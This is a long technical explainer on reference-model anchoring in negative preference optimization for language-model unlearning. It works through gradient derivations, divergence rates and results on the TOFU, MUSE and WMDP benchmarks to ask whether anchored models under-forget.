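# Reference-model anchoring in preference-based unlearning of language models

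## What is preference-based unlearning, and where does the reference model enter?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. With language models, the motive is usually a privacy request, a copyright claim or the wish to remove dangerous technical knowledge. Preference-based unlearning is a family of methods that use the mathematics developers use to steer chatbots towards answers people prefer. These methods treat the text to be forgotten as an answer people disprefer.

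The best-known method in the family is negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization* as a fix for an older, cruder technique. NPO scales each update by comparing the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before unlearning. The reference model acts as an anchor, because the further the model in training has already moved from it on an answer, the less NPO pushes. Researchers have complained that this anchor stops forgetting too early and that it directs updates to the wrong examples, and a fix for one problem may not fix the other.

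### The task and its ideal

The forget set is the part of the training data that the model should unlearn, and the retain set is the rest. The initial model is the model before unlearning. Ideally, unlearning would produce the retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model is far too expensive, so practical methods fine-tune the initial model to try to approximate the retrained one.

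A model retrained without the forgotten material still answers questions about it, mostly fluently and wrongly. Unlearning can therefore fail in two ways. Under-forgetting leaves too much of the target knowledge in place, while over-forgetting suppresses the answers more than retraining would or damages other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field through mid-2026 and found no method that achieves equivalence to retraining.

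Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for its answer. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model unlearns, the retain loss ℓ_r falls as the model does better on what it should keep, and λ sets the balance between the two. The retain loss is usually the next-token prediction loss on the retain set. The debate over anchoring is about which ℓ_f to use.

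### Gradient ascent and why it collapses

The simplest forget loss is log π_θ(y|x), the log-probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer y for prompt x. Minimising it on the forget set is called gradient ascent (GA) because it raises the same prediction loss that training lowered. The hope is that this will undo what the model learned from that data.

When Zhang and colleagues ran GA on invented author biographies, the model's performance on everything else quickly fell to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model briefly improved and then fell too, and its output turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. On the smallest forget set, GA did best at the sixth gradient step and got drastically worse after that. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

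A toy classifier shows the cause. It assigns probabilities to K classes through a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. For an example with input x whose correct class has probability p, the gradient of the GA loss on that class's weights is (1 − p)x. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 0.99 when p = 0.01, so the gradient is weakest while the model still gives the correct class a high probability and close to full strength once that probability is low. From then on, every step moves the weights by about the same amount. The loss also has no minimum, since the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, under conditions that keep the forget examples nearly independent of one another.

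Others have seen the same failure at scale. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), models produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set, even with methods that also trained on retain data. One such model, asked about the future career of an invented writer, began a sentence and trailed off into "running running running". Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which GA raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to the order of 10⁷¹. They also cite a proof that GA pushes internal values in a transformer towards infinity.

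*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, a gradient analysis from 2025, ran GA and NPO on the same biographies and found that GA removes the targeted data more strongly, so weak removal is not GA's problem.

### From DPO to NPO

The repair comes from preference tuning. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human judgement about which is better, and train the model towards the better one. The older procedure first fitted a separate reward model to the judgements and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss does the work of both stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

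$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

The preferred answer is y_w (for "win") and the dispreferred answer is y_l (for "lose"). π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each Δ is a log-ratio that compares the current model with the reference model on one answer. It is zero when both models give the answer the same probability, and negative when the current model is less likely than the reference to give it. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the dispreferred answer's.

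The setting β comes from the older procedure, where it controlled how strongly the model was penalized for drifting from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO constrains this drift implicitly, through the reference probabilities in the loss, without an explicit penalty term.

Rafailov and colleagues constrain the trained model to stay close to the reference model for two reasons. The constraint keeps the trained model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. Only the second reason applies to unlearning, because unlearning uses no reward model. In unlearning, the reference model also contains the unwanted knowledge.

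A forget set supplies dispreferred answers but nothing to prefer. One can invent a preferred answer such as "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues tried it, but models trained that way also tended to plead ignorance on commonsense questions. Maini and colleagues had found the original DPO objective unstable and hard to optimise on the same task. NPO drops the preferred answer instead. Delete Δ_w from the DPO loss, write y for the one answer left and Δ for its log-ratio, and multiply by 2/β:

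$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big)\big].$$

Writing out the sigmoid gives the second form. Deleting Δ_w is equivalent to assuming that the preferred answer's probability stays at its reference value. The factor 2/β only scales the loss, so that NPO's first update, when the two models are still identical, equals GA's.

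Unlike the GA loss, this loss cannot fall below zero. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the loss on an example starts at 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, when the log-ratio is 0. It is about 6.3 when the log-ratio reaches −10 (the answer has become some 22,000 times less likely) and about 0.13 at −50, after which it can barely decrease. Over the same range, the GA loss would fall by 50 and continue falling.

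The reference model affects training only because of the 1 inside the last logarithm. Without the 1, the loss is a multiple of log π_θ − log π_ref. Training cannot change log π_ref, so the updates point in the same direction as GA's. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO's gradient also becomes GA's as β approaches zero. Subtracting a reference score therefore does not change the updates by itself. The anchor comes from passing the log-ratio through a curve that flattens out, so the gradient weight (the factor on each GA update) shrinks as an answer becomes less likely.

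### Three places for the initial model

In NPO, the reference model is a copy of the initial model. An unlearning run can use the initial model in two other ways, and both also keep the trained model close to it.

- Inside the forget loss, as π_ref. This is the anchor proper. It concerns only the answers in the forget set, and it slows the updates that suppress them.
- Inside a retain KL term. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and this term penalises the current model for departing from the initial model's output distribution on retain examples. It can accompany any forget loss, GA included.
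- As the starting weights. Fine-tuning begins at the initial model, and a short run at a low learning rate cannot travel far, whatever the loss says.

The plain retain loss rewards correct answers on the retain set and does not use the initial model. Fan and colleagues' variant, SimNPO, removes the anchor by taking π_ref out of the forget loss, but training still starts from the same weights. A model that ends up close to its initial state is therefore not enough to show that the anchor had an effect.

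### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most results in this literature come from three benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes one of them, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), as the de facto testbed. For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote twenty question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because no other training text mentions these authors, researchers can produce a retrained model for comparison with little compute, by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors.

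Maini and colleagues score the result on two axes. One axis, model utility, covers questions about retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general world facts. Each of these three sets is scored on three measures: the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a score based on the truth ratio. The truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with all probabilities corrected for length. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single value near zero makes the whole score low.

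Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, which is roughly how often a gap at least that large would occur if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test does not distinguish the two models, and by convention anything above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. For Llama-2-7B on the 10% task, the value before any unlearning is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

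The gap has no sign, so a low forget quality can mean that the model forgot too little or too much. In a single GA run, the score is tiny at first because the model can still answer the questions, then rises, then becomes tiny again because the model has been badly damaged. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, and the same gap between distributions gives a lower score when there are more of them. The 1% task has 40 questions and the 10% task has 400, so scores from different forget sizes are not directly comparable.

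*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests models that must forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and one of its scores does show whether a model has forgotten too little or too much. Two other scores measure how much of the text a model can still reproduce word for word (VerbMem) and how well it still answers questions about the text (KnowMem). KnowMem on the retain set serves as the utility score. The fourth score, PrivLeak, uses a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a passage was in a model's training data from the model's loss on it. PrivLeak is the relative difference between the attack's success on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. A value near zero is good, a large negative value indicates under-forgetting, and a large positive value indicates over-forgetting.

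The news results separate the anchor from the retain KL term:

| Forget loss | Retain term | PrivLeak | KnowMem on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | None | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| GA | None | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | None | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| GA | Retain loss | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | Retain loss | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| GA | Retain KL | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | Retain KL | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Retrained model | None | 0.0 | 55.0 |

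With a retain KL term, GA and NPO both stay almost where they began, and GA stays just as close as NPO even though it has no anchor. With a plain retain loss, both overshoot by nearly the same amount. The choice of retain term mattered far more on this measure than the choice between GA and NPO. The retain KL runs also stay closest to the start in the Harry Potter results, though the pattern is weaker.

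Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch (one pass over the forget set) in which utility fell below the retrained model's. All six unlearned models in the table ended below that level, so the rule must have cut every run short, and the starting weights may account for some of the closeness that the KL term seems to produce. GA's near-perfect PrivLeak score of 5.2 comes from a model that can no longer answer anything, so PrivLeak needs to be read alongside utility.

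*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of about 4,000 four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls while scores hold up on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The benchmark has no retrained model as a target, so forgetting too much does not count as an error on the hazardous questions and shows up only as damage to other abilities.

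All of these scores are based on a model's outputs or output probabilities. Shankar and colleagues class NPO as "behavioral suppression", which leaves open whether the knowledge is still in the weights, where an attacker could recover it.

### The original experiments on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with GA, DPO using "I don't know" as the preferred answer, plain training on "I don't know" answers, and KTO, a related preference method. They tested most of these methods both alone and with a retain term. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs in each run and averaged the results over five random seeds.

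When forgetting 1% of the data, some older methods also had a forget quality above 0.05. At 5%, only the NPO variants did. At 10%, every method outside the NPO family was below 0.05, and NPO with a retain loss was the only tested method that stayed above it while largely preserving utility. The unlearned model's answers about forgotten authors were fluent and followed the right template but gave the wrong facts, roughly as a retrained model's would.

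The comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This favors GA, whose forget quality stays near its peak only briefly, but GA still performed worse. In practice, nobody could pick the epoch this way, because computing forget quality requires a retrained model. NPO depends less on the choice of epoch because its forget quality rose and then stayed level.

Much of this performance comes from the retain loss. On the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it further to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. They also tested forget sets well above TOFU's size limit. At 20% and 30%, NPO with a retain loss was again the only method with forget quality above 0.05. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 10⁻³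 with default weights, but recovered when they set the retain weight to 5, with utility above 0.55. At 90%, a weight of 12 had the same effect. For these larger tasks, they still computed forget quality on the standard 10% subset.

This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and 4,000 synthetic question-answer pairs, and results on MUSE were soon less favorable. But no other method had worked on the 10% task, and later researchers treated NPO as the method to improve on. The same year, Fan and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss as their primary baseline, left the retain loss unchanged, and targeted the reference model.

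## How does a frozen reference slow forgetting down?

A frozen reference slows forgetting only through the gradient weight, whose exact form follows from the NPO loss.

### The gradient weight

The NPO loss on one example is (2/β) log(1 + e^{βΔ}), where Δ is the log-ratio. The chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}\,\nabla_\theta\Delta = W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

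Here r = e^Δ is the answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. The two βs cancel, and the gradient of Δ equals the gradient of log π_θ because log π_ref is constant, which leaves the GA gradient times W. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses this form to make NPO easier to interpret, as GA with a weight that training recomputes at every step but treats as a constant when differentiating. Since neither the forget set nor the reference model changes, the reference contributes a single number per answer, which a developer could compute once and store.

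At the first update r = 1, so W = 1 for every example, whatever probability the initial model gave the answer. From then on W depends only on the product βΔ:

| βΔ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −5.3 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |

With β = 0.1, an answer whose log-ratio has fallen to −10 still gets more than half of GA's update. W approaches zero without reaching it. If updates on other examples make an answer more likely than it was at the start, W rises above 1, towards a ceiling of 2. (In DPO the weight depends on the gap between two answers' log-ratios, so both answers affect it.)

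The NPO loss falls as the current model gives a forget example less probability, whether that probability is above or below the reference model's. Only the steepness of the loss changes, so the reference probability is not a threshold, though it is easy to misread as one. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes NPO as penalising the current model when it gives a forget example a higher probability than the reference model does. Taken literally, that rule would never start training, because the two models give the same probabilities at the first step.

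Once an answer has fallen far below its reference probability, r^β is tiny and W is close to 2r^β. This small weight counteracts GA's instability. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* attributes GA's excesses to that division, which magnifies updates on tokens the model has already largely unlearned. At β = 1 the weight cancels the division, so late in training NPO's update is about 2∇π_θ/π_ref, which is gradient descent on the answer's probability, scaled by a constant. At β = 0.1 the weight cancels only a small part of the division.

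### NPO's forget loss never pulls the model back

W is always positive, so the forget loss always pushes the answer's probability down, however far it has already fallen. The loss has a lower bound of zero, which no model reaches. "Anchor" is a little misleading here, because this term doesn't pull the model back towards its starting point.

An explicit KL penalty does. Suppose that an objective charges the model a cost of 1 whenever it gives the unwanted answer, plus β times its KL divergence from the reference model:

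$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \pi(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the older preference-tuning objective with a reward of −1 for the unwanted answer and 0 for all others. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum, the odds of the unwanted answer are e^{−1/β} times their value under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of about 22,000 and then stop falling. If training overshoots, the gradient changes sign and raises the answer's probability again. NPO takes β from this objective, but its own loss has no finite optimum.

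The finite optimum also requires the first term to be bounded below. If GA's log π replaces that term, the loss has no minimum, because log π can fall without limit while the penalty stays bounded. For example, if the reference model gives the answer a probability of 0.6, lowering that probability to zero produces a KL divergence of at most 0.92. In practice, developers compute the penalty on retain data, so it limits changes to forget answers only to the extent that the model's outputs on both kinds of data depend on the same weights.

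### How far an answer falls before the updates fade

Take W = 0.01 as the point where updates have nearly stopped. Solving 2r^β/(1 + r^β) = 0.01 gives r^β = 1/199, so

$$\Delta \approx -\frac{5.3}{\beta}.$$

The effect on the model's answers depends on their length, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the initial model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.99, and unlearning spreads the drop in log-probability evenly over the tokens.

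| Answer length | β | Log-ratio at W = 0.01 | Probability per token at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1 | −5.3 | 0.89 |
| 50 tokens | 0.1 | −53 | 0.34 |
| 5 tokens | 1 | −5.3 | 0.34 |
| 5 tokens | 0.1 | −53 | 0.000025 |

In the first row, the model has forgotten very little. The probability of producing the whole answer by random sampling has dropped from about 60% to 0.3%, which is near-complete success as measured by the loss. But each token still has a probability of 0.89, so a model that always picks the most likely next token will reproduce the answer word for word. In the last row, the same rule has almost erased a short answer. The same β can therefore cause barely enough forgetting for long answers and far more than needed for short ones.

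A single token can also account for the whole drop in the answer's probability. At β = 1, W reaches 0.01 if one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.005 while the other 49 stay the same. Because the weight applies to the entire answer, the updates on those 49 tokens fade as well. This can be good if the one token is the name of an invented author's birthplace, since the model has lost the fact and kept the sentence around it. But if the token is the first word of a stock phrase, the fact may survive in the remaining tokens. At β = 0.1, the token's probability would have to fall to about 10⁻²³ for W to reach 0.01, so the drop probably involves more of the answer.

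Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBURN* that a frozen reference weakens the penalty where unlearning matters most, because the log-ratio is small where the reference probability is already high. The formula only partly supports this. Every answer starts with a weight of 1, so the first penalty is no weaker for a confidently memorised answer. But the weight then depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen in proportion to its starting value. At β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.9 gets almost no further updates below 0.0045, while one that starts at 0.001 keeps getting them down to 0.000005, so the better-memorised answer remains more likely. *CALIBURN* adds that the comparison becomes less informative as the model drifts from the reference. In the formula, the comparison stays exact but yields a very small number.

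The weight W also depends only on the model's confidence in an answer. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IMU* that confidence is a poor measure of how much an example shaped the model's weights, so NPO may put too much emphasis on examples with little influence and too little on those with a lot. This is part of the complaint that NPO emphasizes the wrong examples. Changing β would not fix it, because β changes how fast W falls, but W would still depend only on the log-ratio.

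*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports that the average weight W dropped rapidly from 1 towards 0 as Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU in runs of about 60 steps. With larger β, the updates faded sooner and had a smaller total effect on both the forget set and everything else.

### As β approaches zero, NPO becomes GA

The weight shows why NPO's gradient becomes GA's in this limit: for any fixed log-ratio, r^β tends to 1 as β shrinks, and so does W. The loss itself needs a correction, since its starting value of (2/β) log 2 grows without limit. After subtracting that constant, which has no effect on training, a Taylor expansion gives

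$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}-\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 \;=\; \Delta+\frac{\beta}{4}\Delta^2+\dots$$

The first term is the GA loss, up to the constant log π_ref. The second looks like a penalty on squared distance from the reference model, and for small movements NPO behaves like GA with such a penalty. With only these two terms, the loss would have a minimum at Δ = −2/β and would pull the model back if it moved past that point. The higher-order terms remove that minimum, and the true weight at Δ = −2/β is still 0.24.

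β is small when it is much less than 1/|Δ|. At a log-ratio of −50, W is 0.98 for β = 0.001, 0.76 for β = 0.01 and 0.013 for β = 0.1. A run with a tiny β is indistinguishable from GA over any distance at which GA would still be useful, so it offers no protection against collapse. Zhang and colleagues saw this convergence in a small synthetic experiment. They plotted each run's distance from the retrained model on forget and retain data, and the path of the NPO runs moved onto GA's path as β fell. With a very large β, W drops to almost zero after the slightest decrease in the log-ratio, and the model hardly changes.

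### Linear and logarithmic divergence

GA's linear divergence in logistic regression is one half of a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, and the other half covers NPO. There are two classes, and gradient descent with step size η runs on n forget examples with no retain term. The examples must be nearly orthogonal: the inner product of any two may be at most a constant divided by n, and there can be no more examples than input dimensions. The theorem measures distance by how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed since the start, written ‖X(θ_t − θ_0)‖, where the rows of X are the examples. After t steps,

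$$\|X(\theta_t-\theta_0)\|\;\asymp\;\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}\ \ \text{for GA},\qquad \|X(\theta_t-\theta_0)\|\;\asymp\;\sqrt n\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)\ \ \text{for NPO}.$$

The symbol ≍ means that the distance lies between two constant multiples of the expression. For NPO, the constants depend on β. The theorem shows that both distances grow without limit, but that NPO takes exponentially longer to cover each further unit of distance, while GA covers it in the same time as before.

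The proof first uses near-orthogonality to show that the other examples can change the update to one example's score by at most half, so each score moves almost as if its example were the only one. For NPO, a score's speed is proportional to e^{−β × distance}, where distance is how far the score has moved, so the distance grows like the logarithm of time. Zhang and colleagues bound each score between the solutions of two differential equations of this type, which have the form (1/β) log(1 + cηt/n).

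A single example makes the difference concrete. Let the gradient of its log-probability always have length 1, and measure time so that GA lowers the log-ratio by 1 per unit. Under NPO the log-ratio s falls at the rate W, so ds/dt = −2e^{βs}/(1 + e^{βs}). Integrating from s = 0 gives

$$e^{-\beta s}-\beta s = 1+2\beta t.$$

| Time t | Log-ratio under GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
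| 10 | −10 | −7.9 | −2.9 |
| 100 | −100 | −29 | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 | −7.6 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −76 | −9.9 |

At β = 0.1, NPO stays close to GA for the first ten units of time. Between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000, it falls only from about −53 to about −76, and every further tenfold increase in time lowers it by another 23. The run has effectively ended by then, although its speed never reaches zero.

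The same pattern appears outside the theorem's conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which they unlearned 200 examples from a model with 128 trainable weights, so the examples could not all have been independent. Most methods came close to the retrained model on the forget data within 1,200 steps. GA then diverged on the retain data, with or without a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off, even at ten times GA's learning rate. On the 10% TOFU task, the KL divergence between the initial and current models on the forget set exploded under GA but settled at a moderate level under NPO. The learning rate declined to zero over the run, which would flatten any curve towards the end, but GA used the same schedule and its KL divergence still exploded.

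Moving away from the reference more slowly also slows the damage to retain performance. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies NPO to models trained on graph data, argues from a first-order expansion that the change in retain loss is proportional to the size of the NPO gradient, so a small weight W makes retain performance fall more slowly. The argument assumes that W is far below 1, which is untrue at the start, and it compares damage per step. Damage per unit of forgetting may be no lower. With one example, or with equal weights on all of them and no retain term, NPO follows the same path through weight space as GA but takes longer, so stopping GA at the right moment would give the same model.

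So the weight can improve on a well-timed GA run by varying between examples, so that those already suppressed contribute less to each update, or by changing the balance between forgetting and a retain term. The synthetic experiment offers some evidence for the first, because NPO reached better combinations of forget and retain distance than GA did even without retain data.

### The retain term creates a real stopping point

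In practice nearly everyone adds a retain term, and its gradient can oppose the forget gradient. Suppose that it pushes the answer's probability up with a constant strength c, measured as a fraction of the initial forget gradient. Movement ends where the two are equal, at W = c, or

$$\Delta^{*}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2-c}{c}.$$

If the retain gradient is a tenth as strong as the initial forget gradient, the two balance at W = 0.1, where the log-ratio is about −2.9/β. That is −29 for β = 0.1 and −2.9 for β = 1, which gives the 50-token answer per-token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.93. The balance is stable because if the log-ratio falls further, W drops below 0.1, the retain gradient becomes the stronger one, and the answer becomes more likely again. The combined loss therefore pulls the model towards a finite distance from the reference, which NPO's forget loss alone does not do.

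Dividing β by ten moves this point ten times further out, but making the retain gradient ten times weaker, from c = 0.1 to c = 0.01, moves it only from −2.9/β to −5.3/β. A retain gradient half as strong as the initial forget gradient stops training at −1.1/β, and one equally strong prevents forgetting altogether. This fits the drop in forget quality on TOFU at the highest retain weight. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute that drop to the smaller relative size of the NPO term.

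GA has no such balance under the same assumptions, because its push stays at 1 and the opposing gradient is only 0.1. The retain gradient usually grows as the model deteriorates, but it may not grow enough in time to match the push. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) uses a linear stability analysis to derive a condition under which ascent on the forget set outweighs descent on the retain set and the process becomes unstable. This happens when forget and retain data interact strongly enough relative to stabilising factors such as batch size.

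Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, explain the stopping point more generally. They call a forget loss token-saturating if its gradient on a token's score vanishes as that token's probability goes to zero. NPO's gradient vanishes in proportion to p^β, where p is the token's probability. Once it has faded, the retain term determines where training settles. They conclude that training longer does not help, because extra epochs of the same objective do not move its stationary points. Further forgetting requires changing the forget gradient. GA's gradient does not vanish, but in their runs GA destroyed the model's general abilities within tens of steps.

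The argument rests on the assumption that retain and forget prompts overlap enough for the retain loss to hold up the probability of forgotten tokens. TOFU provides some support for this, since about 44% of the word pairs in its forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set. For losses that saturate, the assumption can be motivated by the fading gradient, but for others, including GA combined with a retain loss, it has to be made directly.

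### What these calculations leave out

The simplification that matters most is treating GA's gradient as constant in length. The gradient carries the factor 1 − p, which grows as unlearning proceeds, while W shrinks. For the 50-token answer at β = 0.1, when W reaches 0.01, each token's probability has fallen to 0.34 and 1 − p has risen from 0.01 to 0.66. NPO's update, which scales with W(1 − p), is then 1% of the update GA would make from the same weights, but still about two thirds the size of NPO's first step.

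If the full gradient scales with 1 − p, the stopping point also moves. An opposing retain gradient a tenth as strong as the initial forget gradient then halts the 50-token answer at a log-ratio of about −73, rather than the −29 given by the simple calculation, and at a per-token probability of 0.23 rather than 0.55. Confidently memorised answers start with unusually weak gradients, so the simple formula can overstate how tightly the anchor holds the model to the reference. The correction matters less at β = 1, because W collapses before 1 − p can grow much.

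Most unlearning runs use AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes training insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If every example's weight in the gradient shrank by the same factor and stayed there, AdamW would eventually restore the step size, and the slowdown would disappear. Runs of 60 or 120 steps are usually too short for that, since the average still includes the large early gradients. Over a long run, though, forgetting may not follow the theorem's logarithmic rate. The weights would still affect the size of the forget gradient relative to the retain gradient, and of one example's gradient relative to another's. The learning-rate schedule, by contrast, ends a run whether or not the forget and retain gradients have balanced.

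For these reasons, it is hard to judge the anchor's strength from a single experiment. Hager and colleagues wanted to make models less certain about easy questions, in order to train a small classifier that detects uncertainty. They report that methods tightly bound to a reference model changed the model's uncertainty only modestly. In their trial on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GA cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077, while NPO with β = 0.1 raised it slightly, to 0.266. A strong anchor would produce this result, but the anchor may not be the cause, because the NPO runs also alternated forget steps with retain steps and used a different learning rate, and calibration error measures forgetting only indirectly.

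One-example calculations also ignore overlap between examples. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out its effect for linear regression with a retain loss. They hold the NPO weights fixed and solve for the point where training settles. With a single forget example, their formula for the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's predictions on it reduces to

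$$\text{gap}=\frac{\rho k W}{1-\rho k W}\;e.$$

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, ρ is the strength of the forget term relative to the retain loss, and k is the example's leverage. Leverage is low if the retain data determine the prediction and high if the example is unlike anything in the retain set. With ρ = 1 and k = 0.5, GA (W = 1) ends with twice the retrained model's error, while NPO with W = 0.1 ends with an error about 5% above the retrained model's. With ρ = 3, GA has no stable solution because ρk is above 1, but NPO with the same W still has a stable solution, with an error 18% above the retrained model's.

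In this setting, a fading weight brings the model closer to the retrained one. This is the opposite of the complaint that the anchor stops forgetting too early, and the retain loss explains the difference. In linear regression, minimising the retain loss alone already produces the retrained model, so a forget term can only push the model past it. A language model that has memorised its training data starts with a retain loss near its minimum, so a few more epochs on the retain set do little to remove what it learned from the forget set, and the forgetting has to come from the forget term.

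This difference is partly visible in the formula. Zhao and colleagues prove that the retrained model's error on the example is 1 + k times the initial model's. If the initial model is off by 0.01 and the retrained model by 0.9, as might happen with a fact that appears nowhere in the retain data, k is 89, and a stable solution requires ρW below about 0.011. So even in the linear theory, a stable solution for memorised facts requires either a very weak forget term or a weight that has already fallen almost to zero.

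## Do anchored models really stay too close to where they started?

Some anchored models do stay too close to where they started, but this depends on the measure, since the same model can look nearly unchanged on one score and changed far too much on another. In published experiments, some models trained with NPO still answer almost every question they should have forgotten, while others have lost most of their other abilities. Few of these experiments isolate the anchor's effect, because the runs also differ in learning rate, length of training text and retain term.

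### Runs that barely forget

The clearest case of under-forgetting comes from a comparison by Yang and colleagues on two tasks. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget biomedical papers and tested it on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Harry Potter books and scored its answers to 500 questions by word overlap with the correct ones. One rival method was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction and holds them in place on retain text. They used MMLU to measure the effect on general knowledge.

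| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Harry Potter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 63.70 | 58.10 | 39.99 | 60.45 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 56.88 | 25.21 | 54.79 |
| NPO + retain KL | 63.16 | 57.67 | 33.62 | 59.47 |
| GA | 24.65 | 25.25 | 0.00 | 24.87 |
| GA + retain KL | 62.77 | 57.29 | 38.29 | 60.18 |
| RMU with retain data | 31.89 | 57.18 | – | – |

On biology, the initial model scored 39 points above guessing. NPO removed one of those points, while RMU removed 32 and kept MMLU almost intact, so this model can lose most of that accuracy without losing much else. RMU needs retain data to do this, and without it MMLU fell to 25.50. But adding retain data to NPO through a KL term didn't narrow the gap, because NPO then forgot slightly less than it did alone. The gap between NPO and RMU was smaller on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where accuracy fell from 44.00 to 36.89 under NPO and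 to 26.93 under RMU.

Comparing the rows with and without the KL term helps separate its effect from the anchor's. On Harry Potter, NPO alone lowered the score by 14.8 points, while NPO with the KL term lowered it by 6.4. GA has no anchor, but with a KL term it also stayed close to its starting scores on both tasks, as it did on MUSE. A weak result for NPO with a retain KL term is therefore poor evidence about the anchor. The biology result for NPO alone is better evidence because no KL term limited the model's change.

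Even there, GA and NPO also differed in their training settings. GA ran at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times NPO's 5 × 10⁻⁶. On the Harry Potter books, GA also trained for three epochs and NPO for one. With these settings, GA would have moved further from the starting model than NPO even if neither had an anchor.

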